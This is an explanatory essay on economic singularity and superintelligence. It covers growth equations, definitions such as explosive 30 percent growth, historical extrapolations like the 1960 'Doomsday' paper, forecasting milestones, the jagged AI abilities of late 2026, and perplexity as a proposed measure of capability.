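# Economic singularity and superintelligence: definitions, speed of transition and forecasts

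## The question and the growth mathematics behind it

An economic singularity, as the economist William Nordhaus uses the term, is a sharp and lasting acceleration of economic growth driven by information technology and AI. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A singularity would show up in output statistics, whereas superintelligence describes what machines can do. People often confuse the two in public debate, partly because the same forecasters address both and partly because many of the forecasts rely on the idea of AI that improves AI.

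Two statements from 2026 sound alike, but one is about economic growth and the other is about what AI can do. In February Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI may bring economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. Most forecasters expect about 2 percent for the United States. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They also cited a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson that puts superintelligence about a year away if AI research can speed itself up through better software alone. Amodei's claim is about growth that official statistics will measure, while the forecast of expert-beating AI could come true even if the systems stayed in a laboratory and sold nothing.

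Fast growth could come before superintelligence. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modeled the US economy under three scenarios. In the most extreme, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 while AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, which is far short of outthinking every expert. However, Anthropic's public guide to the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, says this scenario would likely require AI that improves itself, and such AI might not stay at that level for long. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, calculate that even less capable AI could produce ever-accelerating growth by automating 13 percent of the tasks in every sector, if the tasks left to humans never hold output back, which is a large assumption.

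Superintelligence could also arrive well before faster growth, or without it. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's economic research on transformative AI, told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI which can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists still forecast growth of only 3.5 percent a year. These forecasts are opinions, and economists may rely too heavily on the past. The survey also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and much less because they had different views of how soon such AI would come. RAND analysts used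 growth models and simulation to compare a world where AI replaces workers completely with one where it only assists them. The first grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, which the analysts meant as an upper bound on the gain.

### Two routes to faster growth

AI can raise growth by doing the economy's ordinary work. Adding machines raises output, but each extra machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. If AI can do the workers' part, the supply of labour can grow too. A firm can spend its profits on more AI labour, produce more, and spend again. Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth is that each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

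The second route is through research on AI itself. AI systems find better algorithms or design better chips, which yield more or better AI researchers, and these make the next improvement. This route leads most directly to superintelligence. The two routes reinforce each other, since a richer economy can buy more chips and better AI can take on more jobs, but a forecast may depend almost entirely on one of them. In the 15 percent scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI's help in discovering new ideas raises labour productivity by well under one percent by 2030, and nearly all the extra growth comes from production. They think their figure for research is probably too low, because the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

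### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out a three-step case for the research route in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So this machine could design better machines than people can.
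3. An "intelligence explosion" then follows, and human intelligence is left far behind.

There is a gap between the second step and the third. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's conclusion depends on repetition, because each better machine must design a better one still. But repetition alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better than itself, the next gain is 2.5 percent, and the gains keep halving. Good's premises are all true in this example, and every machine improves on its maker, yet none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first.

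Good did not specify how the gains change as the machines improve. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones did so in 2019, as Davidson and colleagues recount. In their model, a machine's capability grows at a pace that depends on the capability it has already reached, and one parameter sets the returns. Growth fades if each gain is harder to achieve than the last, but if the returns increase, capability goes to infinity at a finite date. Good started from a machine already superior to everyone, whereas current versions of the argument start earlier, with AI that does some of the research while people do the rest.

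### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the increase over a year as a share of the starting amount. The doubling time is often easier to picture. For a rate g that compounds once a year, it is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which at low rates is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. An economy that grows at 2 percent doubles in 35 years; at 4 percent it takes about 18, at 10 percent a little over 7, at 20 percent just under 4, and at 30 percent about 2.6. The approximation fails at high rates. For growth of 100 percent it gives 0.7 years, when the correct figure is one year.

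Small errors of this kind appear even in serious sources. Anthropic's guide pairs growth of 15 percent a year with a doubling every 4.5 years, but at 15 percent, compounded yearly, doubling takes almost exactly 5 years. Doubling in 4.5 years requires growth of nearly 17 percent. In his interview with Patel, Amodei noted that computing power grows threefold a year and then denied that the economy would grow by 300 percent, but a threefold rise is growth of 200 percent. Neither error matters much to the argument around it.

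Two other confusions are more serious. The first is mistaking a change in the level of output for a change in its growth rate. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.5 percent in total over a decade, according to a summary from Princeton (2026) that sets this figure beside Amodei's 10 to 20 percent a year. Acemoglu's number works out to about 0.05 percentage points a year, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of at least 200, not the 20 you get by comparing the figures directly. The second is speaking of doublings without saying how long each one takes. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports the advice of Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and equates this with growth of 100 percent a year. That would mean ten doublings in the decade, but the phrase also fits two doublings, which would need growth of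 only about 15 percent a year.

### When growth depends on size

Let A stand for the thing that grows, whether the capability of AI or the output of the world, and dA/dt for the amount it gains per unit of time. A simple equation covers the cases that matter:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here k sets the pace of growth, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly the gain responds to the size of A. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the gain, so the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential, as in a savings account. If p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the gain, and the growth rate falls as A rises. If p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the gain, so the growth rate keeps rising. Growth is then hyperbolic, and the equation has A reaching infinity at a finite date.

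The difference shows in the doubling times, each of which is 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. In the table, A always starts out growing at 10 percent a year, compounded continuously.

| p | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 | 16.6 | 23.4 | Growth rate falls towards zero |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | Growth rate stays at 10 percent |
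| 1.1 | 6.7 years | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.4 | Infinity after 100 years |
| 2 | 5.0 years | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 | Infinity after 10 years |

In the row for 1.1, the exponent is above the threshold for explosive growth, yet for a generation the curve would be hard to tell from ordinary exponential growth. Davidson and colleagues similarly note that output in their own model may take many decades to diverge when it is close to the threshold. The condition that p is above 1 describes the shape of the curve, but estimating a date also requires the value of p and the starting growth rate.

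Nothing real becomes infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes otherwise. He reads the date at which the equation reaches infinity as physicists read such points in their own equations, as a sign that the model must stop working at some earlier date. Some force that the equation leaves out, too weak to notice at first, comes to dominate, and growth departs from the curve. The equation can still be useful. An exponential describes the early spread of an epidemic well, although it would eventually predict more infected people than exist. A hyperbola, too, may hold for only a short time and still describe an enormous rise.

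The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, which is the equation with p near 2. A larger population had more ideas, and better technology fed a larger population. Davidson, in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, attributes the end of this pattern to the demographic transition of the late 19th century, when higher output stopped producing more people. Technology and machines kept accumulating, but without a growing supply of labour they did not have increasing returns, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Much of the interest in AI as a cause of growth comes from the idea that higher output could again produce more labour, in the form of AI.

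Modelling dA/dt as a power of A is convenient, but some conclusions depend on that choice. Ord shows that if dA/dt equals A × log A, A grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Faster-than-exponential growth therefore doesn't always lead to a singularity, although it does in the power equation.

### How research produces ideas

To say anything about p in the real world, economists need an account of where improvements come from. The usual one goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, later a co-author of the Anthropic scenarios:

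dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is now the stock of ideas, or the level of technology. L is research effort, roughly the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets how productive they are. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1. When it is below 1, researchers duplicate one another's work and get in each other's way. With λ at 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. When β (beta) is above 0, ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With β at 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can produce.

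A fixed number of researchers therefore cannot keep technology growing at a constant rate. That takes an ever larger research effort, which Jones attributed to population growth. A one-time increase in effort, even a large one, leaves the world with more ideas but does not permanently raise the growth rate. This is one reason AI's contribution to research stays so small in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues.

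If AI can do the research itself, L changes from a head count to the number of AI workers that the available chips can run, and better software lets the same chips run more of them. Ord puts this into Jones's equation, holding the stock of chips fixed, and obtains the earlier power equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when λ is larger than β, which means the extra AI researchers more than offset the growing difficulty of the problems. For example, if λ is 0.75, p is 1.25 when β is 0.5 and 0.75 when β is 1.

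Ord writes r for the exponent p, while other authors use r for a different quantity, the returns to software, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both have their threshold at 1. The A in this calculation is narrower than Good's intelligence, because it measures how much AI labour a chip can supply. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion", meaning many more researchers of the same ability. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself smarter.

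### Inputs that replace each other and inputs that need each other

The analysis so far treats labour as a single input and AI as supplying more of it. But work consists of many tasks, and the effect of automating some of them depends on how they combine. Two inputs are substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other, as with two brands of printer paper. They are complements when each needs the other, as with a printer and ink. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

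In a hypothetical economy with two equally important tasks, AI multiplies the output of one while people do the other exactly as before. Total output, as a multiple of its starting level, is as follows.

| How the tasks combine | AI task rises 10-fold | AI task rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 500.5 |
| Elasticity of 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

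In the last row, total output can never more than double, however good the AI becomes. The human task is a bottleneck, an input that limits the total and that nobody has yet managed to automate or speed up. The assumed elasticity alone determines whether output grows 500-fold or only doubles, and authors choose different values for it. The 13 percent threshold of Davidson and colleagues assumes an elasticity of 1, which rules out such bottlenecks. They still consider bottlenecks important, but argue that AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks fast enough. In the two-task economy, that would mean automating the second task as well.

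Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 across tasks, though they acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. Within a task, they assume that AI and people are perfect substitutes. Either a lawyer or a machine can review a given contract, but no number of reviewed contracts can make up for a missing building. They apply the same reasoning to research, where physical tasks limit what automated thinking can achieve.

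## Decide what counts as an economic singularity

The growth equations describe how output could accelerate, but not how much acceleration counts as an economic singularity. Writers use the phrase for several events, and the best-known definition is also one of the loosest. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) defines a singularity as an acceleration in growth after technology crosses some boundary, but he gives no growth rate or minimum duration. He also writes of a singularity "in the sense of unbounded growth", a much stronger condition. An economy whose growth rose from 3 percent to 9 percent and stayed there would arguably meet the first definition but not the second.

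In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson had already used the phrase to mean very large growth in consumption per person, enough to transform living standards within a generation. Total output, by contrast, can grow just because the population does. By Hanson's rough figures, consumption per person was barely growing in 1750, while population grew 0.4 percent a year.

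In *The Economic Singularity* (2016), Calum Chace defines the singularity as the point at which machines do paid work so well and so cheaply that most people can no longer earn a living from a job. Nordhaus reports a similar idea among computer scientists, that superintelligent machines would make people "economically superfluous". Mass unemployment and fast growth need not occur together. If machines did every job for slightly less than people charge, most people could lose their wages while output at first rose only modestly. Output could also double every few years while people stayed busy with the few tasks that machines could not do.

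### The 30 percent threshold

AI forecasters usually prefer a numerical threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth explosive when gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, grows by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate. Nothing in the growth equations changes at 30 percent. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used a range of roughly 20 to 30 percent to define transformative AI, so growth of 25 percent would meet her definition without being explosive by Davidson's.

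Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) keeps the 30 percent threshold but words it more carefully, requiring real gross world product "exceeding 130% of its maximum value over all previous years". The comparison with the earlier peak matters after a disaster. If a war cut world output from 100 to 60 and the economy then grew 40 percent a year, output would reach 84, then about 118, then about 165. All three years would pass a test of 30 percent annual growth, but only the third would pass Erdil and Besiroglu's, because 84 and 118 are below 130.

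Both definitions apply to the whole world, so a growth figure for one country doesn't show that either has been met. China grew by around 10 percent a year for long stretches, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had, while world growth stayed far lower. If a country with a quarter of the world's output grew 40 percent in a year and the rest of the world grew 3 percent, world output would rise by about 12 percent.

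Explosive growth also need not last or accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu argue, as one reason to expect it, that very rapid automation could raise output sharply for a short time, after which growth might fall back. In another of their models, growth settles at a steady rate that can be above 30 percent. Neither case would be a singularity in Nordhaus's sense, because the short burst would not last and the steady rate would be bounded.

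The table shows what some familiar growth rates imply, and which definition a claim at each rate can support.

| Growth a year | Doubling time | Output after ten years | Claim and definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.2 times | What most forecasters expect for the United States; no acceleration |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | Bottom of Amodei's range; Nordhaus's boundary, if it lasts |
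| 20 percent | 3.8 years | 6.2 times | Top of Amodei's range; the edge of Cotra's definition, if the whole world grows this fast |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | "30 percent growth in the 2030s"; the threshold for explosive growth |
| 100 percent | 1 year | 1,024 times | Sholto Douglas's "economic doublings", if each takes a year; explosive growth |

Amodei's 10 to 20 percent would be extraordinary, but anyone who quotes it as a forecast of explosive growth has the wrong forecast.

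### Unlimited growth rates and infinite output

Aghion, Jones and Jones separate two kinds of growth explosion. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every future date, as in Ord's A × log A equation. In the second, output reaches infinity on a particular date, as in hyperbolic growth.

A small change to a model can remove the infinity. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, start from an equation in which AI research speeds itself up and capability becomes infinite in finite time. They then add a fixed delay before each improvement starts to help with further research. However short the delay, capability stays finite at every date, but it eventually grows faster than any exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of capability is multiplied by r, the returns to software, over each delay period. If r is about 1.39, their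 illustrative value, and the delay is six months, the growth rate would double roughly every 13 months.

Nobody could tell the two kinds apart from economic data, because recorded output is always finite. The distinction matters when someone gives a date, because a singularity in the mathematical sense has a date only in a model where output becomes infinite. Adding a realistic lag to the model can remove that date and still leave growth that would feel just as explosive to the people living through it.

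Acceleration can also level off. Nordhaus considers what would happen if people spent a growing share of their money on information goods as these became cheaper. The growth rate of total consumption would rise towards that of the information sector but not beyond it. That rate could be very high, but he does not count the result as a singularity.

### The argument from long-run history

The main reason to take a figure like 30 percent seriously is that growth has accelerated greatly before. Davidson cites estimates that gross world product first grew faster than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3 percent around 1400 and faster than 3 percent shortly after 1900. His colleague David Roodman found that a power law fits the data back to 10,000 BCE, and the fitted curve reaches infinity by 2047. Davidson notes that a naive extrapolation has growth rising from 3 to 30 percent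 within a few decades.

However, growth has already fallen far behind the pace these dates imply. The rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent took about 6,400 years, and the rise from 0.3 to 3 percent took about 500, roughly a thirteenth as long. If the next tenfold rise had been shorter by the same proportion, it would have taken about 40 years, and the world economy would have been growing 30 percent a year in the 1940s, but it still grows at about 3 percent. Davidson compares the long acceleration with the leading economies' steady growth of about 2 percent a year in output per person. From these two trends alone, he would give the steady trend more weight for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and the accelerating trend increasing weight for later decades.

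The most famous extrapolation of this kind was about people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reasoned that humans differ from fruit flies in a milk bottle, which compete for food as they multiply. Humans communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow faster. The three researchers fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and obtained

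N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ (tau) is the number of years left until late 2026. This is hyperbolic growth with p very close to 2, so each doubling takes about half the time that remains. World population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. As Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out, the formula had it doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

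The formula's typical error was about 7 percent over nearly two millennia of data, and it predicted well for another three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says it began to fail around 1993. The formula gives about 17 billion people for 2016. The real figure a decade later, in October 2026, was about 8.3 billion, according to *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (TechSpot, 2026).

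The predicted day, 13 November 2026, has now passed. This alone is weak evidence against the forecast, because the choice of day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday) and the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years, which runs into 2032. Stronger evidence is that population departed from the predicted curve decades ago. Its growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, because the demographic transition broke the feedback from output to population. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and they mentioned suggested means such as legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. The birth rate has since roughly halved. As the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs, the forecast made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children.

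So the curve fitted well while its mechanism worked, but nothing in the fit indicated that the mechanism would stop. The curve also can't show whether AI will restart the feedback. Evidence on that has to come from what AI can do and what it costs.

A single curve probably never fit all of history, either. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) refitted population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth before 1700 followed a much slower path, which would have reached infinity in 3130. The pace roughly quadrupled around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. For the next three centuries, population followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030. This is hard to reconcile with the 1960 paper's claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. Yakovenko now expects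 population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. TechSpot's count is already higher, but Yakovenko used World Bank totals, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' figures.

### Hanson's growth modes

A sudden change of pace around 1700 fits better with the view that the economy has passed through a few distinct growth regimes. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted two million years of world output with a series of exponential "modes", each with its own fixed doubling time. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the doubling time is gradually falling to 6.3 years under industry. The average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best simple hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. Hanson's model fits better partly because it has eight adjustable numbers,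 while a hyperbola needs only two or three.

Each mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculates that if a new mode arrives and the jump is of similar size, world output will double every one to two and a half weeks, possibly within the next century. He calls this estimate remarkably precise, but it generalises from three jumps, including the one from the evolution of animal brains to human hunters. His simpler version, which adds the modes together, gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

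The preferred version has since overestimated growth. In it, industry overtakes the older economy in 2020, when its formula puts world growth at about 5.5 percent a year and rising, halfway between the rates of the two modes. Actual growth has stayed nearer 3 percent. The early data are also weak. Hanson took most of his output series from the economist Brad De Long, who estimated output in distant periods from population, relying on evidence that people long lived close to subsistence. For most of the two million years, the model's output figures therefore reflect little more than population size.

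Hanson's account also makes it harder to cite history as a precedent for a singularity. If history is a series of exponentials, the world has moved to a higher growth rate several times but has never had a long period in which the rate kept climbing. A new mode in which output doubled every year would be explosive growth and a singularity in Nordhaus's looser sense, but neither of the explosions that Aghion, Jones and Jones describe.

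This objection is weaker if new modes keep appearing. Suppose that every mode multiplies output by the same factor and runs a hundred times faster than the last. If the industrial mode lasts 300 years, the next lasts three years and the one after that 11 days, so the whole infinite series would take about 303 years. Output would become infinite by the end of that time, even though growth was exponential within every mode. Hanson thinks it unreasonable to expect an infinite series, and argues only that one more jump is worth considering. The record before 1800 is also too coarse to rule out a smooth acceleration. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats both continuous acceleration and a new mode as possible explanations of modern growth.

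### What output statistics leave out

Gross world product mostly measures things that have a price. Suppose a family paying a tutor $3,000 a year switches to an AI tutor that is free and just as good. The family saves $3,000 a year, but the lessons disappear from measured output, and the total recovers only if the tutor finds other work. If the same thing happened across much of medicine, law and education, AI could transform daily life while the growth figures looked ordinary.

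Falling prices can distort the figures in the other direction. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. How much this adds to growth depends on the prices statisticians use to combine computing with everything else. For example, people in a hypothetical economy might spend 99 percent of their money on goods that never change and 1 percent on computing. If each year computing halves in price and people buy twice as much of it, its share of spending stays at 1 percent.

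If statisticians value everything at first-year prices, output after ten years is 99 + 1,024, more than 11 times its starting level. Measured growth passes 30 percent in the seventh year and then approaches 100 percent. If they update the prices every year, as American statisticians have done since 1996, the same economy grows by less than 1 percent a year and ends the decade about 8 percent larger. Fixed prices produce a singularity even though 99 percent of spending goes on things that never improved and, as Nordhaus remarks, consumers cannot eat electronic output.

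Even when agencies update prices every year, their statistics omit new products until the agencies start tracking them, often after the steepest price falls. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore define output as what agencies would measure if they included new products and sampled at least as adequately as the best agencies do today. This condition would matter a great deal if output doubled every few weeks, because an agency that collected prices once a year would be comparing two almost unrelated economies. It does little about free goods, which today's agencies largely leave out.

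Output also includes machines that households don't consume. A new data centre counts as investment when a company builds it, even if nobody later finds a good use for it. If an automated industry spent all its income on more chips and robots, it could, once large enough, raise gross world product by 30 percent a year while households bought no more than before. That would meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth but not Hanson's definition of an economic singularity, which requires consumption per person to soar.

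## Decide what counts as superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is a little looser than Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which allowed no exceptions. Bostrom did not say how large a margin counts as "greatly" or how many exceptions "virtually all" allows, so people who agree on what a machine can do may still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

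The advantage could take three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a living one, so it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists today, across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, perhaps in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees.

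These forms are good at different things. Suppose a project has 100 steps, each of which takes a researcher a week and depends on the result of the previous step. A single AI researcher that works 100 times faster finishes in a week. A hundred AI researchers at human speed may still need the full 100 weeks, although they could finish a hundred separate projects as quickly as the fast one could. Neither can finish if a step needs an idea that no human-level mind would ever have. For this reason, Bostrom thought quality superintelligence was in some sense the most capable form. He also argued that any of the three could eventually build the other two, so the differences matter most early on.

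Software is easy to copy, so a company whose AI matched one good researcher could soon run a million copies if it had enough chips. Even if no copy was smarter than the original, together they might already count as superintelligence in many individual fields, because they would work day and night and far outnumber the people in the field. The case is weaker for science as a whole. The world has roughly nine million researchers, so a million more working at human speed would be a large but not vast addition, whereas at 50 times human speed they would do the work of 50 million.

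Even that overstates the gain if the copies think alike and make the same mistakes, which would mean a low λ in Jones's equation. Ord's "labour explosion" would produce this collective kind of superintelligence, and anyone who predicts "superintelligence by 2028" should say whether that kind would count.

### Milestones on the way

Forecasters often use milestones that come before superintelligence, because superintelligence is loosely defined and less capable AI could already change a great deal. In 2016, Open Philanthropy adopted the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition avoids having to define intelligence. It includes a collection of narrow systems that together remake the economy, and excludes a superintelligence that never leaves the laboratory. However, nobody can be sure that such a revolution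 is happening until it is well under way. Cotra's growth range makes the idea measurable, but only through its effect on output.

The AI Futures Project, Lifland and Halstead's forecasting group, uses a sequence of milestones based on what AI can do. The wording for Automated Coder comes from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the wording for Superhuman AI Researcher comes from Lifland and colleagues, and the test for superintelligence comes from the group's forecasting model.

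| Milestone | Test | What stays vague |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | How to tell before the change is complete; how much of it to credit to AI |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Companies never face this choice; how long they would have to adjust |
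| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | How many copies the company can run, and at what cost |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Which tasks are on the list; how many exceptions are allowed |
| Superintelligence | AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | How to measure a lead in most kinds of work |

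Engineers can still be useful when the Automated Coder milestone arrives. Suppose a company's engineers would produce 100 units of software without AI, AI would produce 110 without the engineers, and the two together produce 400. The milestone has arrived because the company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, but laying them off would still cut its output by almost three quarters.

The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone compares workforces rather than individuals. A company might prefer the automated workforce because it is larger and faster, even if the company's best human scientist has better ideas than any single copy of the AI. So AI could reach this milestone as a collective superintelligence in a single field.

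The definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI varies even within the AI Futures Project. The group's early 2026 update requires AI "at least as good as" top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November, Lifland and colleagues describe it in one place as AI that can automate all white-collar work, and in another as AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks. Automating the work is a different standard from beating the experts, since AI could replace nearly all accountants without being better than the top ones. AI that did beat them might still be unable to sign an audit, because the law requires a person to do it.

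Their forecast of 35 to 65 percent before 2028 is for this milestone, not for superintelligence, since matching or narrowly beating experts falls well short of the test in the last row. Chess is one of the few skills with a scale for applying that test. If the median professional is rated 2,500 and the best player 2,850, the lead is 350 points, and superintelligence at chess would begin 700 points above the best player, at 3,550. The strongest chess programs have ratings around that level, although mostly from games against one another. No comparable scale exists for writing a legal brief or running a laboratory.

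### An uneven case: the AI of late 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many optimization problems. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported both results, the first in his post *The Mathocalypse*. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also resolved in November with the help of AI.

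The same generation of AI is poor at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. With so few pairs, chance typically moves a score by about 5 points, so 60 percent is only weak evidence of any skill, but the shortfall from 77 is harder to explain by chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near 50 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

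Differences in feedback probably explain the contrast. A computer can check a formal proof, so a developer can train a model on huge numbers of attempts and reward the ones that work. But it may take years to learn whether a research proposal was good, and even then experts often disagree.

The mathematical results also seem to involve more than one of Bostrom's forms. Live Science reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for one person working full time, so the number of agents and their speed may account for much of the achievement. The Unique Games proof looks more like a difference in quality. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that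 the proof introduces a completely new construction.

One could reasonably call this AI superhuman at proving theorems, but it is not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, because mathematics is a small part of "virtually all domains". It falls short of Top-Expert-Dominating AI for the same reason. It probably falls short of Superhuman AI Researcher too, since choosing what to work on is a large part of research. This last judgment is less certain, because *TASTE* covers only safety proposals and a company with enough chips might try every idea instead of choosing. Lifland and colleagues still treat Superhuman AI Researcher as a future milestone.

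Automated Coder is the most borderline case, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has been reached because that depends on what a company would do if it had to choose. Transformative AI has not been reached, because the world economy is still growing at about 3 percent a year. That could change without further advances in AI if businesses made much more use of the systems they already have.

AI researchers call such uneven ability "jagged". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a couple of years that is "still going to be jagged", according to an interview transcript on Versolexis. He means AI that can do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. The AI Futures Project used AGI to mean AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a much stricter standard. Brockman's forecast could therefore be right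 even if AGI as the group defines it is still years away.

Because AI's abilities are uneven, it could prove a famous conjecture without being superhuman in general. It could also fail at a puzzle and still be superhuman in general, because "virtually all" leaves room for exceptions. If the weakest important skill is the last to reach expert level, AI will by then be far beyond experts at most other things. The time between Top-Expert-Dominating AI and superintelligence could then be short, and much of the effect on the world could come before either.

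### Perplexity as a scale

All of these tests depend on someone's judgment. A number would be easier for rival companies to agree on, and on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman proposed one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

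The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability P to the token that actually follows, that token's surprisal is −log₂ P. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that this is the smallest number of bits needed to store the token for someone who has the same model, so a better predictor is also a better compressor.

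Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. In pretraining, when a model learns from a vast body of text, developers try to reduce the average surprisal itself, also called log-perplexity or loss.

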